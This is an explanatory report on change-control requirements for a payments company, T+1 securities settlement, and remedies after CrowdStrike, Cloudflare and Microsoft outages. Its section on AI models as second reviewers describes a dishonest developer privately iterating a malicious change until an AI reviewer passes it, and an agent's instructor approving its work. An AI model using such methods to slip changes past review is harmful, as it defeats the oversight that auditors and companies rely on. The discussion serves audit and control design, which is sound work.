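Suppose the payments company is listed in New York, handles card data and owns a licensed EU subsidiary, so it has to follow all three sets of rules. A developer finds a rounding error in the fee program.

She starts with a short written request that explains the problem and which merchants it affects. She then corrects the code in her own copy. The main branch, the copy the company builds its product from, is protected. The platform rejects direct edits to it, so she has to propose her change instead.

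A colleague reviews and approves the proposal, and a release manager from another department confirms the review and approves the release. If the developer then edits the code, the platform cancels both approvals so that she can't get a harmless version approved and then replace it.

Automated tests check the fee calculation and look for security flaws by scanning the source code and attacking a running copy. A build server then packages the approved code and adds a cryptographic signature. Production servers reject any package without a valid signature, so nobody can substitute a different one along the way.

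The pipeline's own machine account installs the package, and no developer has its password. Each stage adds an entry to a log that the people in the process cannot edit or delete, so an auditor can trace the running program back to the approvals and the original request.

| Stage | What Sarbanes-Oxley auditors usually look for | PCI DSS 4.0.1 | EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | A reason for the change | Tracking of changes and their impact (6.5.1) | Purpose, scope and timeline (Article 17) |
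| Protected main branch | No unauthorized program changes | A review that nobody can bypass (6.2.3.1) | Integrity of source code (Article 16) |
| Reviewer and release manager | Approval by people with authority and competence | A reviewer other than the author, plus management approval (6.2.3.1) | An approver independent of the requester and implementer (Article 17) |
| Tests | Results from before the release | Tests for common software attacks (6.5.1) | Static and dynamic testing (Article 16) |
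| Signed build | A match between approved and running code | Only approved changes in production (6.5.4) | Protection against manipulation (Article 16) |
| Machine account | No production access for developers | Separate environments and roles (6.5.3, 6.5.4) | Segregation of duties (Article 21) |
| Permanent log | Records to inspect | Logging (Requirement 10) | Documented changes and identifiable users (Articles 17, 21) |
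| Emergency path | A record and a later review | No exception to review before release (6.2.3) | Approval after the change (Article 17) |

The rules differ most on emergency changes. If the fee program fails at 3 a.m., an engineer might use a temporary account to install a repair, and a colleague could review it the next morning. The EU rules allow this and require firms to assess and approve such changes afterward. Under AS 2201, a control can have occasional deviations and still be effective. But the code-review rule in PCI DSS has no emergency exception, so for card systems the company needs a second person on call or an automated review that runs in minutes. DORA, the research program, advises teams to make the normal process fast enough for emergencies, which would avoid the problem.

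An automated pipeline can replace a lot of paperwork. At Morgan Stanley, an engineer counted 81 steps to create and approve the paperwork for one line of code, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, which quotes the bank's Gus Paul. A complete log also helps assessors, because a program can search a year of entries for any change without an approval. The PCI Security Standards Council advises assessors to check every item instead of a sample where automated testing makes that possible.

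### When a company cannot separate the roles

A company with three engineers may need the same person to write code and run production. Auditors can then accept a compensating control in place of segregated duties. Under AS 2201, if a small company doesn't have enough staff to segregate duties, the auditor should evaluate the alternatives it uses. For example, the company could send its finance director a daily list of all production changes to compare with the approved requests.

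The alternative has to be precise enough to prevent or detect a material error. Suppose the payments company earns $80 million a month in fees, and an error of $5 million in the year's accounts would be material. The finance director compares each month's fees with a forecast and investigates any difference above 2%, or $1.6 million. A faulty program that added $1.5 million every month would never trigger an investigation, and it would put the year's accounts wrong by $18 million. To catch a steady error before it reached $5 million, the director would need a limit of about $417,000 a month, or 0.5%. If fees normally differ from the forecast by more than that, she would investigate false alarms most months and would need a different control.

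Timing also affects which alternatives work. A later review may be enough for Sarbanes-Oxley, because a company can correct its fee revenue before it publishes its accounts, but it cannot recall stolen card numbers. For small teams, PCI DSS suggests an earlier safeguard, which is to give a developer powerful access to the development environment and a separate, limited account for production. This reduces the damage she can do by accident or an intruder can do with one stolen password. It does much less to stop a dishonest developer, who has both passwords.

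### Ways around the pipeline

An administrator who can change the pipeline can bypass every check in it. He could turn off the protection on the main branch, add his own code, and then turn the protection back on. The machine account would deploy the code as usual. KPMG warns that people with this level of access can bypass a company's other controls. *Auditing Standard ASA 315 Identifying and Assessing the Risks of Material Misstatement* (2021), from Australia's Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (AUASB), also mentions controls over "administrative or powerful users".

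The company can store the pipeline's settings as code and require a second person to approve changes, but someone usually keeps the power to override this requirement in an emergency. Alerting another department to each override would make overrides harder to hide. PCI DSS guidance also recommends that different people manage access and audit functions. If the administrator can delete log entries, the alert may be the only remaining evidence of an override.

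A developer with two accounts can approve her own work, because the platform checks only that the account names differ. She might have an ordinary account and an administrator's account, or know the password of an account that runs automated tasks. The EU rules address this by requiring a unique identity for each staff member and limiting shared accounts. The company can apply the same idea to approvals by linking every account to an employee and rejecting any approval from the employee who wrote the change.

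Reviews that exist only to fill the log are harder to detect. If a colleague approves 2,000 lines of code in 20 seconds, the log still contains a valid approval from a qualified person, and an auditor who checks only for the approval will pass it. PCI DSS guidance acknowledges that reviewing code is tiring, and recommends reviewing small amounts at a time and monitoring reviewers' workloads. The platform already records when each review starts and ends, so a company can look for implausibly fast approvals. An auditor could also have an expert repeat a few reviews, which is the strongest kind of evidence under AS 2201.

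### An AI model as the second reviewer

None of the three sets of rules settles whether an AI model can be the second party when an AI model wrote the code. AS 2201 and the EU regulation do not address AI reviewers. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* comes closest to an official answer, but it is non-binding guidance.

The PCI Security Standards Council reasons that AI systems should not give management-level approvals because they are not people and "cannot accept or take on responsibility". AI can write, test and deploy software, but a human should be involved and responsible from beginning to end. AI can also provide input to an approval decision and carry out the decision. Similarly, the council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows AI to help review documents in compliance checks, but the human assessor remains responsible for the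 result.

PCI DSS allows automated code review, so review by an AI could plausibly qualify, though an AI could not be one of the "individuals" in a manual review. The payments company might therefore have one model write the fee correction and another review it, provided that an authorized person approves the change. It is unclear how closely that person must examine it. For software patches, the council accepts anything from blanket approval to separate approval for each system, depending on the risk. A blanket approval for all AI-written code would record a person's name in the log but involve little human review, which is hard to reconcile with the council's advice against fully automated pipelines.

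AS 2201 calls for controls to be performed by "persons possessing the necessary authority and competence", and an AI model is not a person. The company could instead present the model as an automated control, which the auditor could test with deliberately faulty changes. But the auditor would struggle to rely on last year's test. Reusing a test suits stable programs, whereas an AI model may produce different outputs from the same input, and its supplier may replace it several times a year. A failure of this control would also be serious, because the auditor's trust in the fee program depends on the control that approves changes to it.

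The EU regulation requires the approving function to be independent but does not specify that it must be human. A bank could argue that an AI reviewer run by its risk department is independent of its developers. The argument would fail if the developers could edit the reviewer's instructions.

Even if auditors and regulators accepted an AI reviewer, it would be a different safeguard from a human colleague. It can read every line of every change without getting tired. If the same model wrote the code, however, the review may repeat the author's mistake, as happened with Citibank's three approvers. A dishonest developer can't collude with the AI reviewer, but she may be able to run the same model privately and revise a malicious change until it passes, whereas a human colleague would probably get suspicious after repeated attempts.

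Many companies may first face a simpler version of the problem, in which a developer tells an AI agent to correct the fee program, the agent proposes the change from its own account, and the developer approves it. The log shows a different author and approver, but the developer controlled both. The council's principles call for holding a single human responsible for what an AI system does. If that human is the developer, the company should treat her as the author and require someone else's approval. To enforce this, the platform has to record who instructed the agent and prevent that person from approving its work.

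## Securities settlement after the move to one day

Securities settlement is the exchange of securities for money after a trade. Its rules have created pressure to remove people from workflows, whereas accounting and card-security rules tend to keep them in. On May 28, 2024, the United States cut the time between most trades and their settlement from two business days to one. The new cycle, known as T+1 (trade date plus one day), leaves little time for people to compare and correct records.

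### From an order to a settled trade

Suppose an investment manager in Boston buys 90,000 shares at $40 each for three pension funds, through a broker, at 3 p.m. on a Monday. The trade is binding once the broker executes it, but the shares still have to reach the right funds. SEC (2023), the rule that shortened the US settlement cycle, describes the steps that follow.

- **Allocation:** the manager tells the broker how to divide the shares, such as 50,000 for one fund, 30,000 for another and 10,000 for the last.
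- **Confirmation:** the broker sends back the details of each part, including the price and quantity.
- **Affirmation:** the manager, or a bank or broker acting for her, replies that those details agree with her own records.
- **Settlement:** on Tuesday the depository, which keeps the central record of who holds the securities, moves the shares and the money.

People once did much of the confirming and affirming by hand and by phone. If the manager's records showed a price of $40.12 and the broker's showed $40.21, someone had to call the broker to find out which was right. Someone also had to supply the settlement instructions, which are the account details that determine where the shares and money go.

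Affirmation by a person resembles an approval step but is weaker. An unaffirmed trade can still settle if a firm submits it to the depository separately, at a higher price. The person affirming can dispute the record of a bad purchase but can't undo it.

Software can now do the comparison, as described in *The Key to T+1 Success* (2024) by the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), which runs the main US settlement systems and sells matching software. The manager and the broker each submit their version of the trade. If the two agree, the program creates the confirmation, affirms it and lines the trade up for settlement. People get involved only if the versions differ. Because each firm supplies its own record, the comparison keeps some of the independence that Citibank's three approvers lacked.

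### Five hours instead of a morning

Under the two-day cycle, firms had until 11:30 a.m. on the day after a trade to affirm it. The cutoff is now 9 p.m. Eastern time on the day of the trade. The stock market closes at 4 p.m., so the time available after the close fell from 19.5 hours to five. Under the industry's timetable, managers should finish their allocations by 7 p.m., which leaves two hours for confirmation and affirmation, according to DTCC's *Report recommends the industry target at least 90% of all trades* (2024).

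Staff were asleep for much of the 19.5 hours, so clock time is a poor measure of the working time they lost. The trade association AFME (2022) estimated that a similar move in Europe would cut the time for post-trade work by 83%, from 12 hours to two. This was a forecast by a group urging caution, and it doesn't measure what happened in the US.

Regulators accepted the loss because waiting is risky too. Either side could go bankrupt before a trade settles, and clearing houses collect money from their members to cover that risk. The *T+1 After Action Report* (2024), by DTCC and the trade associations SIFMA and ICI, found that the fund at the main US stock clearing house shrank by $3 billion after the move, to an average of $9.8 billion. The SEC had proposed the shorter cycle partly in response to turbulent markets in 2020 and 2021.

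### Two rules to speed up the paperwork

Before the change, firms affirmed only about 68% of trades on the trade date. Some told the SEC that they needed no new rule, because late affirmation already cost them money. The SEC replied that these costs were often small and that a slow firm could pass them on to others.

The SEC's Rule 15c6-2 requires brokers to have either written agreements with the other parties or written policies for completing allocation, confirmation and affirmation as soon as technologically practicable, and no later than the end of the trade date. The policies must include target times, a way to investigate discrepancies and a record of how often the work finishes on time. The SEC first proposed allowing only agreements, but brokers objected that they would have to police their own customers. The rule doesn't make a broker liable for a customer's lateness. DTCC's depository,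 not the rule, sets the 9 p.m. cutoff.

The SEC's Rule 17Ad-27, *Straight-through processing by clearing agencies that provide a central matching service*, requires companies that run matching services to have policies "reasonably designed to facilitate straight-through processing" and to publish a yearly report. The report must show how many confirmations firms affirm on the trade date and how much they rely on manual processes. Bank supervisors generally want a second person to see a transaction, but here the SEC considered it essential to eliminate tools that encourage or require manual processing.

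### Affirmation rates and failed trades

In January 2024, 73% of trades were affirmed by 9 p.m. (DTCC, 2024). Two days after the switch to one-day settlement, DTCC (2024) reported that the share had risen to 94.55%. DTCC's *Equities by the Numbers* (2026) has the most recent figures.

| Date | All trades | Affirmed by a prime broker | Affirmed automatically | Affirmed by a custodian or manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
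| January 2024 | 73% | 81% | 92% | 51% |
| May 29, 2024 | 94.55% | 98.6% | 97.5% | 84.29% |
| July 2024 | Nearly 95% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| April 2026 | 94.80% | 98% | 97% | 80–87% |

A custodian is a bank that holds a fund's securities, and a prime broker does a similar job for hedge funds. The range in the last row runs from 80% for trades that only a custodian affirms to 87% for trades that either a custodian or the manager affirms.

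The rise from 73% to about 95% in trades affirmed by 9 p.m. overstates the improvement, because 9 p.m. was not the deadline in January. Firms were already affirming about 90% of trades by the old deadline, which was the next morning. The share affirmed on time therefore rose by about five percentage points, though firms had far less time. Much of the shift to earlier affirmation came just before the switch. The 9 p.m. rate was 74.95% in March, according to DTCC (2024), and 88.39% in May.

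Custodians and managers who affirm their own trades handle most of the trades that still miss the cutoff. In April 2026, they handled 29% of the eligible volume but about three-quarters of the late trades, based on DTCC's rounded figures. Many were only slightly late. Where only a custodian affirms, the affirmation rate rose from 80% at 9 p.m. to 91% by midnight, which suggests that many of these trades had nothing wrong with them.

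DTCC's *Central Matching Service Provider (“CMSP”) Annual Report* for 2025 gives an average of 89% for "manual" affirmation and 99.55% for DTCC's main automatic method. The report counts every affirmation outside DTCC's automatic workflow as manual, so a custodian's own software may have done some of them.

Critics had reason to fear a jump in the share of trades that fail to settle on time, but the rate barely changed. For trades that go through the clearing house's netting system, which offsets purchases against sales, it was 2.00% in May 2024 and 2.14% in April 2026. For other trades at the depository, DTCC's figures show a rise from 2.83% to 3.01%. However, Global Trading's *Affirmation rates up after US T+1 go-live* (2024) gave the May average under the old cycle as 3.24%, and against that baseline the rate fell.

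### Errors that matching can't find

Higher affirmation rates show that firms agree on their records sooner, not that they make fewer mistakes. If late affirmation had been causing many failures, the failure rate should have fallen as affirmation improved, unless the shorter cycle caused new failures that offset the gain. The published averages don't show whether such an offset occurred. DTCC says that affirmed trades commonly fail because someone lacks the shares or the money, which agreeing on the details doesn't fix.

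Cancellations may be a closer measure of mistakes, though firms also cancel for other reasons. In most months of 2025, firms canceled less than 0.5% of the allocations and confirmations they sent to DTCC's matching platform, about the same as under the two-day cycle. The exception was April, when markets were volatile and firms canceled about 0.7% of confirmations.

Comparing the buyer's and seller's records also does not reveal a mistaken trade that both sides recorded accurately. Citigroup's mistaken share sales in 2022 were real sales, so the comparison would not have exposed the error.

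Both records of a trade can also contain the same mistake if they draw on the same source. DTCC's database of settlement instructions automatically fills in account details for about 89% of the allocations that managers submit to its platform. If the database has the wrong account for a pension fund, two records that both use it will match despite the error.

### The work left for people

In April 2026 firms sent DTCC about 3 million confirmations a day. A 5.2% miss rate would mean roughly 157,000 missed the cutoff each day. Many needed only more time, but people still have to resolve disagreements over price, quantity or account. DTCC has added a chat function to its matching platform so staff at the two firms can resolve these while looking at the same trade. DTCC also deliberately keeps some processes manual, because clients need them or because automation would cost more than it saves.

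Settlement instructions need maintenance as well. DTCC says its growing store of cash instructions removes the need for call-backs (phone calls to verify account details) and that this reduces fraud. Whether fraud falls depends on who can edit the database, as with the manufacturer's supplier records. Custodians, prime brokers and other source providers manage nearly 60% of the instructions directly, which should be safer than having each trader's office enter them.

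Foreign investors must also obtain dollars a day sooner. CLS, the main international system for settling currency trades, kept its existing timetable, and SIFMA, ICI and DTCC reported that its volumes stayed consistent with past trends. Funds that lend out their shares must recall them quickly when they sell, and the industry recommends sending recalls by 11:59 p.m. on the trade date.

The 9 p.m. cutoff for affirming trades is 2 a.m. in London, so a London manager who wants a person to affirm them needs night staff or someone in another time zone. Many foreign investors rely on a US custodian. Before the change, many custodians let clients share one account number in DTCC's system, which could make it hard to tell who was late. In December 2023, firms affirmed only 43% of the trades under shared numbers by 9 p.m., compared with 80–90% for managers outside the US who had their own numbers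 and affirmed for themselves. Unclear responsibility may explain part of this gap, but the managers who affirmed for themselves may simply have been better organized.

### Europe's turn in October 2027

The European Union, the UK and Switzerland plan to move to one-day settlement in October 2027. In these markets, a local broker and custodian match their instructions inside the depository before settlement, rather than use the American affirmation process. Europe also has many depositories, so the two sides have to agree on where the trade will settle.

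DTCC is turning that requirement into an automated check. Since December 2025, its platform has warned firms that leave out the place of settlement. DTCC planned to start rejecting such trades in September 2026, but its *Same‑Day Match Rates* (2026) gives the date as October 3.

According to the same page, firms on DTCC's platform matched 98.6% of German trades, 98.4% of Swiss trades and 97.6% of UK trades on the trade date in early 2026, but only 88.6% of Irish trades. These figures are somewhat reassuring about Europe's readiness, but they cover only firms that have already bought matching software. Firms that still match trades by email or spreadsheet are the bigger concern. At an industry panel covered by A-Team Insight, one speaker warned that a firm that did nothing to prepare would fail to settle 30% of its trading activity on time. EU rules impose cash penalties for late settlement.

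### No documented return to a longer cycle

The American change best fits the outcome "replaced by an automated check", although no settlement disaster prompted it and people can still affirm trades manually. Firms automated the comparison because of an approaching deadline.

This section has no documented case of a market that lengthened its cycle again or restored manual checks after problems with T+1. The 2024 report by SIFMA, ICI and DTCC lists nine jurisdictions that had adopted the one-day cycle, planned to, or were exploring it, and none that had reversed. This is weak evidence that no market has reversed, because the list tracks adoption, its publishers led the American move, and it came out less than four months after that move. DTCC's later figures cover US market performance, so a systematic search of other countries' rules could still find a reversal.

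The closest thing to a retreat from one-day settlement was an exception the SEC made before the American rule took effect. It had proposed ending a longer cycle for certain new share and bond offerings priced after 4:30 p.m. An industry group objected that unexpected legal and paperwork problems, such as waiting for a local court's approval, could make these deals settle late. The SEC gave these offerings two days, down from four. Parties to other trades can also agree to a longer cycle if they do so when they trade. DTCC also has a procedure for extending the affirmation cutoff.

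### One firm against a shared deadline

Suppose the Boston manager's firm decides that an employee must compare every confirmation by hand before affirming it. The firm receives 2,000 a day, and each comparison takes two minutes, or about 67 hours in total. If the confirmations arrive at 7 p.m., the firm needs 34 people to finish by 9 p.m. Under the old cutoff, 12 people would have been enough, because they could have continued from 7:30 to 11:30 the next morning.

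The firm would need more people on busy days. On April 7, 2025, DTCC's confirmation system processed over 5.8 million transactions, about 2.3 times the 2024 daily average. If the firm's volume rose by a similar factor, it would need 78 people for two hours.

If the firm hired too few people, it would miss the cutoff on many trades. According to DTCC, submitting a trade late that night costs the side delivering the shares three times as much as submitting it on time, and the side receiving them twice as much. Some late trades also lose the clearing house's guarantee and the benefit of netting. The firm's brokers would have more trades to chase, and the SEC expects that brokers may charge slow customers more. A competitor that kept its matching software would avoid these problems.

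Regulators could remove the penalty by lengthening the cycle for everyone. The clearing house would then probably need a larger fund, and American trades would no longer settle on the same schedule as those in Canada and Mexico. This mismatch would become a bigger problem as more markets switch to T+1. According to Swift, T+1 instructions rose from 12% of its cross-border settlement messages in 2023 to 35% after the North American change.

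Shared systems are hard to change. DTCC recently proposed replacing the US affirmation process with a matching process closer to the one used in other countries. Clients agreed in principle but had other priorities, affirmation rates were already high, and no regulator required the change. DTCC dropped the idea for now and will rebuild the existing process on newer technology by the end of 2029.

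This supports the lock-in view for any check that has to happen between a trade and its settlement. But the Boston firm can still review orders before it sends them to the broker, when a person can still prevent a bad trade. The firm could also have two employees compare only its 100 largest confirmations each evening. At two minutes per confirmation, they could finish before 9 p.m.

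## What companies changed after software outages

A software company can often withdraw a bad change within minutes, which a firm can't simply do with a settled trade. Companies that release changes many times a day therefore try to limit how many machines receive each one before a fault shows up. The usual method is a staged rollout, in which a company releases a change to a small share of machines or users first and expands the release only if measurements stay normal. Several large outages since 2024 began with changes that skipped these stages, and the companies responsible published unusually detailed accounts of what they did next.

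### How a staged rollout works

Suppose a security company has to update 8.5 million computers, Microsoft's estimate of how many a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed in July 2024. The company first updates 1% of them, or 85,000 machines, then waits an hour while programs compare crashes and lost connections with their normal levels. If more than 0.1% of the updated machines stop reporting, the rollout halts and a program restores the previous version. Otherwise the update goes to 10% of machines, then 50%, then all of them, with an hour's wait before each step.

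If the update crashes every machine it reaches, the company has 85,000 broken machines instead of 8.5 million. A first group of 0.1% would reduce that to 8,500 but make uncommon faults harder to detect. The waits also delay the update by three hours for half the machines, which leaves them exposed for longer if the update protects against a new kind of attack.

Staging can miss slow faults. If the update causes crashes only after 24 hours, it will pass all three waits, and every machine will have it 21 hours before the first crash. Rare harms can get through too. A fault that affects one machine in 100,000 would hit about 85 of the 8.5 million, but the chance that it hits none of the first group is

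(1 − 0.00001)^85,000 ≈ 0.43

or 43%. Even if one or two machines did crash, nobody would be likely to pick them out from the ordinary crashes. Finally, a rollback won't bring back any customers' files that the update deleted.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. New versions of the sensor went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which CrowdStrike calls Rapid Response Content, skipped these stages. CrowdStrike treated them as configuration data instead of code, and wanted to send them out quickly as attackers changed their methods. A program called the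 Content Validator checked the rules before release.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a type of rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the sensor supplied values for only 20. The tests and the first four rules all allowed any value in the last field by using a wildcard, so the sensor never tried to read one. On July 19, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value there. The validator passed the rule because it was also built to expect 21 values from the sensor, much as Citibank's three approvers shared one misunderstanding. The sensor tried to read the missing value, and Windows crashed.

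CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. This protected machines that had not yet received it, but customers still had to restore those that had crashed. About 99% of sensors were back online by July 29. Releasing the rule to a small group of machines first would almost certainly have exposed the fault, because a machine with the rule crashed the next time Windows sent the sensor a certain kind of routine notification.

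Most of CrowdStrike's repairs were automated checks. By July 27 the sensor could no longer read past the end of its list of values, and the company's build tools compared the number of fields with the number of values. CrowdStrike corrected the sensor to supply all 21 values, and sent both sensor fixes to customers with older versions. It allowed only a wildcard in the last field of these rules, and scheduled a stricter validator for August 19. New tests use a specific value in every field. The company also began testing every new rule, rather than relying on a test of the first rule of each type. Two outside firms started reviewing the sensor's code and the company's release process.

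CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages as well. Each rule goes to a small test group and then to increasingly larger groups, and the company collects measurements after each step before continuing. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists this work as complete by August 6, less than three weeks after the outage.

Customers also gained a choice over when and where to install new rules. A hospital's IT manager could try each update on a few spare computers before allowing it onto the rest. This restored a human approval step for customers who use the option, although the person approving works for the customer instead of CrowdStrike. That person knows less about the rules than CrowdStrike's staff do, but more about which machines must keep running.

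### Two Cloudflare outages in three weeks

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, so a fault in its network can make those sites unreachable. In its plan for preventing further outages, Cloudflare (2026) explains that it already released software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, but that configuration changes, which alter how the software behaves, could reach 90% of its servers within seconds.

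The outage of November 18, 2025 began with a change to permissions in a database, according to Cloudflare (2025). Every five minutes, a program used that database to produce a file of traits for telling bots from people. After the change, the file contained duplicates and grew past the limit of 200 traits, though it normally had about 60. The software that read it crashed on servers around the world. Most traffic recovered about three hours later, after engineers replaced the file with an old copy. (Cloudflare later put the main failure at about two hours and ten minutes.)

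Cloudflare was making the database change gradually, but this gave no protection because each bad file still went to every server at once. Parts of the database produced good files while others produced bad ones, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This confused the engineers, who at first suspected an attack.

On December 5, Cloudflare engineers were gradually releasing a defense against a flaw in React, which many websites use. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the change, so they turned the tool off through a global setting. Cloudflare (2025) reported that they followed the standard procedure, but nobody had used it on that type of rule before, and doing so triggered a programming error that had gone undetected for years. Customers accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic lost service for about 25 minutes.

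A second person would probably have approved the December change, since it followed the procedure and the tool had no effect on customers' traffic. Having a person approve each version of the November file would have been impractical because the program produced 288 a day.

After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to roll out configuration changes in stages, but it hadn't finished doing so before the next outage. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* predicted that customers would find a second outage with similar causes unacceptable. Cloudflare temporarily locked down all changes to its network and prioritized repairs over other work, under the name "Code Orange: Fail Small".

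Cloudflare completed the program in April 2026. A new system, Snapstone, packages configuration changes and releases them in stages. Each team defines in advance what counts as a failure and how long to wait. If a stage fails, the system reverses the change automatically. Software that can't read a new configuration should now keep using the old one. Cloudflare says "in most cases" its own configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

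Cloudflare also wrote mandatory engineering rules. An AI reviewer checks all code against them, and possible violations get additional manual review. One rule bans the coding shortcut that crashed servers in November. Cloudflare claims that these rules would have stopped both outages, which is plausible because each involved a recognizable kind of coding mistake. This is little evidence of how well the review would catch faults that no rule covers. The announcement also gives no figures on how many changes the AI flags or how often people then reject them.

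Security restrictions had slowed Cloudflare's engineers during both outages, and only a handful of people could use the emergency tools. The company also made these tools more widely available and built backup ways to authorize access to 18 important services. More than 200 employees practiced using them in April 2026.

### A fault that passed every stage

Microsoft was already using a staged rollout when Azure Front Door, its service for routing traffic to websites, failed on October 29, 2025. Years earlier, it had described how it sent all code and configuration updates through stages. A faulty configuration passed every health check because it caused crashes only later, when a background process ran. By then, Microsoft explained, the system had saved the faulty configuration as its "last known good" copy. As a result, the rollout's waiting time did not catch the fault, and the usual method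 of rollback did not work.

Microsoft temporarily blocked customers from changing their Front Door settings. When a customer asked how long this would last, a moderator on Microsoft's support forum said the restrictions ended on November 5 (Podlawski, 2025). Microsoft's list of repairs includes finishing the processing of each configuration before moving on, detecting crashes earlier, and adding stages with longer waits. Microsoft says a change can now take up to 20 minutes to spread "for added safety" and that it is working to shorten the delay. Once an outage is over, companies can face pressure to shorten waiting periods, just as they can face pressure to remove approvals.

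### Automating a manual deletion

Cloudflare's outage of February 20, 2026 is the clearest example here of a failure after a company removed a human step. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses (prefixes), and Cloudflare announces them to the rest of the internet. When a customer wanted to remove a prefix, Cloudflare staff did part of the work by hand. Tuber and Trumic (2026) write in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that such manual work was risky because it was so close to production. Cloudflare automated it as part of the Code Orange program.

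The new cleanup program was supposed to request a list of prefixes awaiting deletion, but it sent the label "pending_delete" without a value. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, infers that the server needed something like "pending_delete=true". The server treated the empty value as if the label were missing and returned every customer prefix, which the cleanup program then began deleting.

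The program withdrew about 1,100 of Cloudflare's 4,306 customer prefixes before an engineer stopped it 50 minutes later. Cloudflare says the incident lasted six hours and seven minutes, but its timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, an hour less. Many customers could restore their own prefixes through Cloudflare's website. For about 300 prefixes, the program had also deleted the settings that connected them to Cloudflare's services, so engineers had to send a new configuration to every server.

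Reviewers and testers had concentrated on the steps a customer would take and had not tested what happened when the cleanup program changed customers' data on its own. The test environment's simulated data was also too unlike the real data to reveal the problem. The faulty code had been in the main copy for 15 days, since February 5, but the fault hadn't shown because the program wasn't running yet.

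The manual process had also limited how quickly mistakes could accumulate. The program withdrew about 22 prefixes a minute. An employee handling requests one at a time might have deleted the wrong prefix, but probably would not have deleted 1,100 before anyone noticed. Cloudflare plans to recreate this limit with a "circuit breaker" that stops unusually fast or widespread withdrawals. A limit of 100 withdrawals would have stopped the program in under five minutes. The company also plans to require a stricter format for requests, release address data in stages, and make it possible to restore an earlier version quickly.

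That system was still under development when the outage happened. Hochstein calls such gaps unavoidable because a known risk remains until the protection against it is ready. The work does take time, but Cloudflare could have kept the manual process until the circuit breaker was running. Cloudflare's remedies don't include a return to manual deletion, although staff may have gone back to it while the cleanup program was off.

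### Where Cloudflare added a second person

Cloudflare planned to add a human approval step after an outage on February 6, 2025. An employee responding to a complaint about a phishing site accidentally disabled R2, the file-storage service that hosted the site, and R2 was down for 59 minutes. Cloudflare (2025) blocked its tools from disabling the company's own services, and removed the option to disable products from the screen for handling complaints until it had better safeguards. It also planned to restrict unusual shutdowns to a smaller group of senior staff and to require a second person, either a manager or someone on an approved list, to approve them.

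R2 failed again six weeks later. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers replaced the credentials that R2 used to reach its stored data. They left out part of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the service. They then deleted the old credentials, which caused visible errors an hour later. For the next 67 minutes, customers couldn't save files, and about 35% of attempts to read them failed.

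Cloudflare moved this task to a release tool that specifies the right environment. Its written procedures now also require at least two people to validate the changes, which had been an "implicit standard". Jones doesn't say whether two people had validated the changes that day. A second person reading the command might not have helped, because the engineers left out the same part of it again during the repair. Cloudflare now also requires engineers to confirm in the system's logs which credentials are in use before they delete the old ones, which gives reviewers independent information.

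### Sorting the remedies

The six outcomes do not fit these outages exactly, because most of the actions may never have needed a person's approval. Here, "restored for fewer cases" includes approvals that a company added for the first time.

| Outage | Remedy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Checks on fields and values, wider tests | Replaced by an automated check |
| | Staged rules with waits between groups | Replaced by an automated check and a holding period |
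| | Customers' choice over updates | Restored for fewer cases, if customers use it |
| Cloudflare, February 2025 | Blocks on disabling its own services | Replaced by an automated check |
| | Second person's approval for unusual shutdowns | Restored for fewer cases |
| Cloudflare, March 2025 | Release tool that specifies the environment | Replaced by an automated check |
| | Written two-person rule, confirmation from logs | Restored for fewer cases |
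| Microsoft, October 2025 | Full processing of each change, earlier crash detection | Replaced by an automated check |
| | More stages and longer waits | Replaced by a holding period |
| Cloudflare, November and December 2025 | Staged configuration, automatic reversal | Replaced by an automated check and a holding period |
| | AI review that sends violations to people | Replaced by an automated check, and restored for fewer cases |
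| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Circuit breaker, stricter requests, staged address data | Replaced by an automated check |

The table omits CrowdStrike's outside reviews and Cloudflare's emergency access, which don't control whether a change takes effect. It also omits the freezes at Cloudflare and Microsoft, which delayed changes only temporarily. None of the companies announced that a person would approve every change or described any shift in who would bear the next loss.

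Companies brought back the strictest human approvals for rare manual actions, such as shutting down a product or replacing credentials. For frequent changes, they mostly added automated checks and waiting periods, as the lock-in view predicts. But these changes only weakly support that view, because only the February 2026 outage clearly followed the removal of a manual step. The other cases mainly show how companies protect processes that were already automated.

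Companies may also have added approvals without announcing them. Cloudflare's two-person standard for replacing credentials became public only because the process failed, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether a person approved the July 19 rule before its release. First accounts of an outage can also be incomplete. InfoQ (2025), relying on Microsoft's first review, reported that Azure Front Door's safety mechanisms had broken down. Microsoft later explained that the health checks had all passed because the crashes came after the checks.

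On the other hand, Cloudflare did announce its second approver and extra manual reviews, and a company trying to reassure customers has a reason to mention such steps. Unannounced approval of every change is also implausible where there are many changes, as with the bot file. It is more plausible for another Cloudflare service, which started just over 50 deployments in a week in April 2026. At 15 minutes each, one person could review those in about 13 hours. Auditors who sample a company's change records could tell whether anyone reviews the changes, but they don't publish those records.

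## Delays and checks added back to instant payments

Cloudflare and Microsoft were free to slow down their own configuration changes. Banks are less free to delay instant payments, because customers rely on the speed and EU law now requires it. Even so, rising fraud has led several governments to restore some of the delays and checks that instant payments had removed.

### How a payment becomes final in seconds

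Before the UK launched its Faster Payments system in 2008, a transfer between banks usually took about three working days. Suppose a woman in Leeds now uses her phone to send £4,000 to a builder. Her bank checks her identity and balance, compares the payment with her usual behavior, and sends a message through the central system to the builder's bank, which confirms that the account can accept the money. The builder can spend the £4,000 within seconds, although the two banks settle with each other later. Neither the woman nor her bank can cancel the payment once it arrives.

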